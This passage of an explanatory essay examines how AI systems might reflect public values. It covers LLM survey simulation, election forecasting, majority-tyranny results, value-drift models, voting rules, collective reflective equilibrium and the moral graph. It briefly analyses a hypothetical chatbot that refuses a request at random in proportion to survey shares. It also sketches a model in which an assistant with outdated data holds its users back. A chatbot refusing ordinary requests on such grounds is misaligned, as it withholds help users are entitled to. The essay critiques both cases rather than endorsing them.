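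Across four small models, the method's answers had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.27 to 0.29 from the real GlobalOpinionQA answers. Asking the same models directly how people in a country would answer gave distances of 0.32 to 0.42. The method also did better than training on survey shares for three of the four models. That training gave a distance of 0.22 on one model but 0.54 on another, which was worse than asking that model directly.

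The comparison shares a weakness with the tests on OpinionQA. Although the questions were new to the method, the survey results were public years before the newest of these models, whose training text may have included articles about the results.

### Predicting new groups

New groups are harder to predict than new questions because a model with no data on a group has to rely on general associations with such people. SubPOP's results on held-out groups are encouraging, but those groups were broad, all within the United States, and the training data covered many overlapping groups. A model trained on how Democrats and women answer can use both to predict how Democratic women will answer. It has much less relevant data for a small religious community or a country with few surveys.

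*Demographic Pluralism* also shows a problem with combining groups. The researchers estimate a group's size by multiplying the shares of its traits. If 20% of adults are over 65 and 40% of adults have a degree, the method estimates that 8% are over 65 with a degree. But if only a quarter of older people have degrees, the correct figure is 5%. Even so, these rough estimates should be better than none.

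Giving every group the same weight produced slightly more accurate totals than weighting by estimated size, for all four models. This is odd because weighting by size would give exactly the right total if the group predictions and sizes were correct. The researchers found that errors were larger for groups that had more weight when weighted by size, so equal weighting reduced the influence of the worst predictions. Equal weighting is a reasonable correction on this benchmark, but it works because errors partly cancel, and they may not cancel in the same way for another population. It also doesn't help a developer who needs the views of each group separately.

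### Predicting later dates: the 2026 Senate races

The clearest way to rule out memorized results is to predict something that hasn't happened yet. Argyle and colleagues partly did this, since GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, but they knew each voter's party and predicted individual votes. Verasight went further by forecasting the results of 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026.

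Verasight adjusted a detailed model of the population to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 profiles from it for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each simulated voter would choose each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

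| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which squares the miss in each race, averages the squares and takes the square root. Much of it comes from the lean toward Republicans, which both methods shared. Since

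RMSE² = (average lean)² + (variation around the lean)²

the remaining variation is 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 points for the polls. The polls were still ahead, but by less than a point. The simulation was therefore fairly good at telling which states were more Republican than others, perhaps because Verasight had already built the 2024 results into its profiles. It was worse at estimating how far the whole country had moved since then.

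Fourteen races in one election are limited evidence, because national swings affect all of them together. If the electorate had moved toward the Republicans instead, the method with the larger Republican lean might have been more accurate. The test also used preliminary returns. But Verasight's explanation of the errors is plausible. The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents who don't lean toward either party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Party labels and past votes are of little use in predicting how these people will vote, so a forecast needs current information about them.

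Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for simulation. Voters choose between two main options, past results are available for every state, and party predicts most votes. Questions about how AI should behave have none of these advantages, and opinion on them can change quickly, as it did on local data centers. Verasight has also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results are not yet public, so the same comparison will soon be possible for opinions instead of votes.

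## Should recorded views decide what AI does?

Even if a survey or simulation told a developer exactly what share of the public holds each view, the developer would still have to decide whether an AI system should act on those views. The case for doing so is a short argument:

1. An AI system should act on the values of the society it serves.
2. A good dataset records those values.
3. Therefore, the system should do what the dataset supports.

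Both premises need qualifying, and the conclusion doesn't say what the system should do when people disagree.

### Majorities that are wrong

A society's values can be mistaken. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that people once widely believed that women should be subordinate to men and that white people were superior. An accurate survey of such a society would have recorded these prejudices. In some studies of dilemmas like the Moral Machine's, people still discriminated by race, social class or disability. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* makes the same point about rationing medical care, where public support for a principle doesn't by itself show that it is right.

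A majority can also outvote the same minority again and again. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine's data, which averages people's weights for features such as age. They imagine a population of two groups whose members all share their group's weights. Each set of weights is an arrow of the same length, and φ is the angle between the two arrows. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on φ/180° of them. The averaged arrow lies at an angle θ from the majority's, and the minority gets its way in θ/φ of the disputes. For a minority with a share α of the population,

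tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The table shows the results for a minority of 20%.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% |

The minority always wins less than its 20% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. It does even worse if people can misreport their weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that makes the average equal its own true weights. So if the reports reach a point where neither group can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute.

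The Moral Machine's users had little reason to answer strategically, because their answers did not control any cars. The proof shows that people could answer strategically if a developer announced that their answers would control cars. The table's results, by contrast, are based on the assumption that everyone answers honestly.

Losing a vote is only sometimes unjust. People who are outvoted on how formal a chatbot should be have little to complain about. They have a stronger complaint if the majority wants the chatbot to withhold reliable medical information that they need. Letting the minority win in proportion to its size wouldn't solve that problem, because people need accurate medical answers every time.

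### The democratic reply

Even if majorities can be wrong, it isn't obvious that a developer should correct them. Its employees are a small, unusual and unelected group. Savulescu and colleagues make a similar point about moral philosophers. Ethical theories rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions, which also change with the wording of a question. Ignoring the public could therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that in a democracy, public support is a reason for a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

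This is a strong reply to a developer who would ignore the public, but it doesn't show that a survey should decide what AI does. Democracies don't govern by opinion poll. Voters can remove their representatives, courts protect individual rights, and a law can be legitimate even if most people dislike it, as long as the public had a part in making it. Survey respondents often don't know that their answers might govern anything, and they rarely get to review the result. A developer could come closer to democratic practice by protecting some rights from any vote and publishing its reasons whenever it overrules the public, as OpenAI did on tailored political messages.

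### What a dataset has to decide first

Treating a dataset as a record of a society's values hides several choices. The risk researcher Seth Baum groups them under standing (whose views count), measurement (how researchers identify those views) and aggregation (how they combine them). He argues that a society has no single overall view for an AI system to find, and that designers can't leave these choices to the system because they have to be made before it can start.

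A survey of American adults leaves out children, future generations and people in other countries who use the same chatbot. Even one person's views are hard to measure. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the Moral Machine's researchers in which 76% of participants preferred self-driving cars that save the most lives. When asked what they would buy, participants rated a car that protects them and their families at 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. Participants may sincerely hold both views, since the first is about how everyone's cars should behave and the second is about their own car. A dataset that recorded only one would misrepresent what they think.

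Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basic unit at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out what produced them. A common model in AI research says that a person chooses option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here U(c) is how much the person values the option, and β is how consistently they choose what they value. Reversing both signs doesn't change the model's predictions, since (−β) × (−U) equals β × U. The model therefore fits a person's choices equally well whether we assume they seek what they value or avoid it. Researchers can reasonably assume that people seek what they value, but this assumption doesn't come from the data.

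A single score also can't represent values that a person is unable to weigh against each other. Suppose someone can't rank a career in nursing against one in music, and still can't when the nursing salary is slightly higher. If "can't rank" meant an equal score, nursing would have the same score as music at both salaries. But the person prefers nursing at the higher salary to nursing at the lower one, so no set of scores fits.

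Tan and colleagues would instead have everyone affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and align the system with them. A user may enjoy flattery and still agree that a good assistant shouldn't flatter, so asking people what a good assistant should do seems better than asking which reply they like. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails, so Baum's questions about standing and aggregation remain.

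### Records that go out of date

A dataset can be accurate when researchers collect it and wrong a few years later. The simulation by Tomašev and colleagues shows how an assistant with old data could also slow its users down. At each step, a person's values move a fraction w of the way toward the values that suit current conditions, and a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's picture of the person. That picture in turn moves a fraction λ of the way toward the person's actual values. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by

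lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. In the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant updated its picture a fifth as fast, the lag would be six times as large as it is without an assistant.

These figures follow from the assumptions that assistants pull people toward their past views and that there is a best set of values for any given conditions. The model shows that frequent updates would reduce the harm from any such pull, but it doesn't measure how strong the pull is in real life.

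Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheap way to update. The method describes each person's tastes as a weighted mix of a few shared scales. A "jury" of these personal models ranks possible replies, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because the scales stay fixed, adding a new juror requires only a small number of comparisons, and the oldest jurors can be dropped. If the jury comes from the last ω rounds of recruitment and public values move by at most δ per round, outdated jurors add at most

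(ω − 1) × δ / 2

to the error. For five rounds, that is twice the movement in a single round. Using fewer rounds keeps the jury more up to date but also makes it smaller, which increases sampling error.

Freedman tried the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with moral priorities set by hand. Juries from a single century chose the same reply under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, while mixed juries did so in one of three. This suggests that the voting rule matters most when people's values differ most, though simulated jurors can't show how real values have changed.

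The fixed scales are a weakness because they may not cover moral concerns that emerge later. The method also tracks changes for better or worse, so updating keeps the record current but doesn't make its values any better. If a society returned to 16th-century values, the method would track that change just as accurately.

### Why matching shares is not a policy

Suppose a record is current and representative, contains nothing unjust, and shows that 60% of people want a chatbot to refuse a certain request while 40% want it to answer. Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot would refuse 60% of the time. A survey simulator should reproduce that split, but a chatbot that did so would treat identical users differently for no reason. The majority would also get very little of what it wants, because a user can keep asking, and the chance of getting at least one answer in five tries is 1 − 0.6⁵,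 or 92%.

Matching the shares also makes the chatbot right about fewer individuals, as it does with simulated respondents. The chatbot would do what a randomly chosen person wants 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always refused.

Acting in proportion to the shares amounts to picking a member of the public at random and doing what that person wants, which economists call a random dictatorship. Feffer and colleagues note the advantages that a minority gets exactly its share of decisions and nobody gains by lying. They also cite the objection that it leaves too much to chance. Chance is harmless when a chatbot recommends one of several good novels, and may even add variety, but it is a poor way to decide who gets help with a dangerous request.

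Always following the majority isn't necessarily right either. A yes-or-no question can miss an answer that most people would accept. For example, many people who say an AI should refuse a request about picking locks might be content with a general explanation of how locks work. To find such an answer, a developer needs people's reasons as well as their votes.

### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

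Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use the theory of voting to handle disagreement. Developers who pool ratings into one reward model are already combining votes. Freedman cites a 2023 proof that this standard procedure amounts to a Borda count.

For example, suppose three of five people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A by seven points to six, although three people prefer A. B may well be a good compromise, but a developer who doesn't know that the training works like a Borda count can't explain why B won.

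An explicit rule for combining people's views is easier to examine and criticize than an implicit one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on when alignment methods provably violate properties that a fair rule should have. No rule has every desirable property, as voting cycles illustrate, so choosing a rule is itself a value judgement.

Some rules can give minorities a fair share of influence without randomness. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules that are proportional over a series of decisions. A simple one divides each person's vote by one plus the number of earlier decisions they won. Suppose a group of 60 people and a group of 40 disagree on five questions. The larger group wins the first by 60 to 40. Its votes then count half, so the smaller group wins the second by 40 to 30. After five questions,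 the larger group has won three and the smaller group two, no matter how the tie on the fourth is broken. Unlike random refusals, this rule gives every user the same policy on each question.

The paper also tests proportional rules on Moral Machine data. A single model trained on everyone's combined choices performed much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that it favors the majority. Proportional rules would correct this, but the one in the example counts all questions equally, so a minority could win on trivial questions and lose on the ones it cares about. Voting rules also take people's views as they are, so if most voters are prejudiced, even a well-designed rule may produce a prejudiced policy.

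### Testing public views against ethical theories

Collective reflective equilibrium is meant to filter out such views. In reflective equilibrium, a method developed by the philosopher John Rawls, a person adjusts their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Savulescu and colleagues start from the public's judgements instead. Researchers first screen the data for wording effects, misunderstandings and unrepresentative samples. A group that could include policymakers, ethicists and members of the public then compares the remaining judgements with the leading ethical theories. The more theories a judgement fits, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. If a judgement conflicts with all reasonable theories, the group discards it, however popular it is.

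They apply the method to the Moral Machine's results, using three theories. Their Kantian view requires equal treatment and rules out sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarianism favors whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism bases the choice on what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident.

| Preference | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
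|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Discard |

The screening in this example seems too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues trust the data partly because so many people took part, but adding more volunteers doesn't make a self-selected sample representative. They also find little sign of framing effects, although Bigman and Gray had shown that almost everyone chooses to treat men and women equally when given that option. The comparison with ethical theories caught this error, which supports having both steps.

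The method is less helpful when theories disagree. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready procedure for these cases, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* concedes that it isn't clear when to modify the theory and when the intuition. The category-splitting problem also arises for theories as it does for values, because the outcome depends on which theories are on the list. If the group counted two versions of Kantian ethics separately, two theories would support the preference for saving more lives and two would oppose it.

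### How the moral graph works

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, rely on participants themselves to judge which values are better. Their *moral graph* is a network of values in which a link from one value to another means that people consider the second one wiser in a given context. They build it as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says what the chatbot should take into account.
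2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what they pay attention to in similar choices of their own. It ignores considerations that are merely practical, and summarizes the rest on a "values card".
3. Software merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, a person who relied on discipline learns that curiosity works better.
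5. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gains a link.

A new value is wiser than an old one in this sense if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

To find the best value for a context, the researchers use PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. The score of value v is

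score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u)

The sum covers every value u with a link to v. L(u) is the number of links that leave u, N is the number of values, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. B and C each have one incoming link, so they would tie in a simple count. B's PageRank score is 1.85 times A's, and C's is 2.57 times A's. C scores higher than B because its link comes from B, which has a higher score than A.

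### What the moral graph experiment found

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 Americans representative in age, sex and political affiliation. They used three requests, about abortion, a child who won't do homework, and the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. The median participant took 15 minutes. The process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they ranked the values.

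Participants were happy with the process. When they saw their own value placed between one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise, 89% said its position was fair. An appendix makes a much stronger claim, describing the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. The first description is safer, because people can think their value was ranked fairly and still prefer it. Participants also rated the process higher than two other samples of 300 people rated public votes on Polis. This doesn't show that the graph is the better guide for an AI system, because people may simply find a private interview about their own values more pleasant than voting on strangers' statements.

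The researchers hoped that the graph would bring out the knowledge of people with relevant experience. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgements came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging but rests on a single value, which about 13 of those participants had expressed.

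The links are less certain than they look in the finished graph. If 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per link on average. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a reader who agrees may just be responding to a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge this risk of model bias. They could test for it by giving other participants a story in which the same person makes the opposite change. If many of them also saw a gain in wisdom, the link would mean little.

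The interviews may also remove disagreement instead of resolving it. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The card that came out of the interview was called "Religious Adherence" and was about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate the participant's own faith, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The card omits both that limit and any judgement about whether abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues are often right that slogans express people's values poorly, but this participant sincerely believed that abortion is wrong, and that is the value judgement Americans disagree about.

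The paper leaves training a model on the graph to later work, so the experiment shows how people felt about the process, not how a resulting AI system would behave. Participants can also be wrong about which value is wiser. In the 16th century, for example, they might well have agreed that a person becomes wiser by moving from tolerance to obedience.

### Would people accept the outcome of reflection?

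People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to settle the question. To find out, researchers in 2022 surveyed about 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. As expected, respondents disagreed about moral questions. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years.

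The researchers then asked whether a good social policy is one that comes from a particular source or meets a particular test. The seven options were:

- a representative body, such as an elected government
- a team of world-class experts
- a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree
- very long thought about the issue
- whatever maximizes happiness
- whatever most people consent to
- whatever the respondent's friends and family agree with.

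Respondents rated each option in four situations. The first had no further description. The second was a future society in which everyone is well educated, well-meaning and smarter than the smartest people today. In the third, this society came to hold the opposite moral view to the respondent's, and in the fourth it did so on abortion.

On average, respondents approved of all seven options in the first situation, and approved more strongly in the ideal society. Approval fell when the outcome contradicted their beliefs, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, average approval stayed positive for every option except friends and family. Deliberative polls show that discussing an issue can change people's views, but this survey suggests that many people might accept a process even when they still think its result is wrong.

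That would be an important finding if it held up, but the evidence is limited. The sample was not nationally representative, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Respondents also expected most of these processes to move toward their own views. They were told to assume otherwise in the last two situations, but it is easy to accept defeat when it is hypothetical and the society is made up of geniuses. An average can also hide a minority who would never accept the outcome, and these may be the people who care most about the issue.

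Respondents' approval of several processes doesn't settle which one to use, either. They most often named democracy as their favorite, but a vote and a debate between experts could reach opposite conclusions about abortion. The survey also didn't mention AI, so it doesn't show whether the same people would accept a verdict from a chatbot that simulated such a debate.
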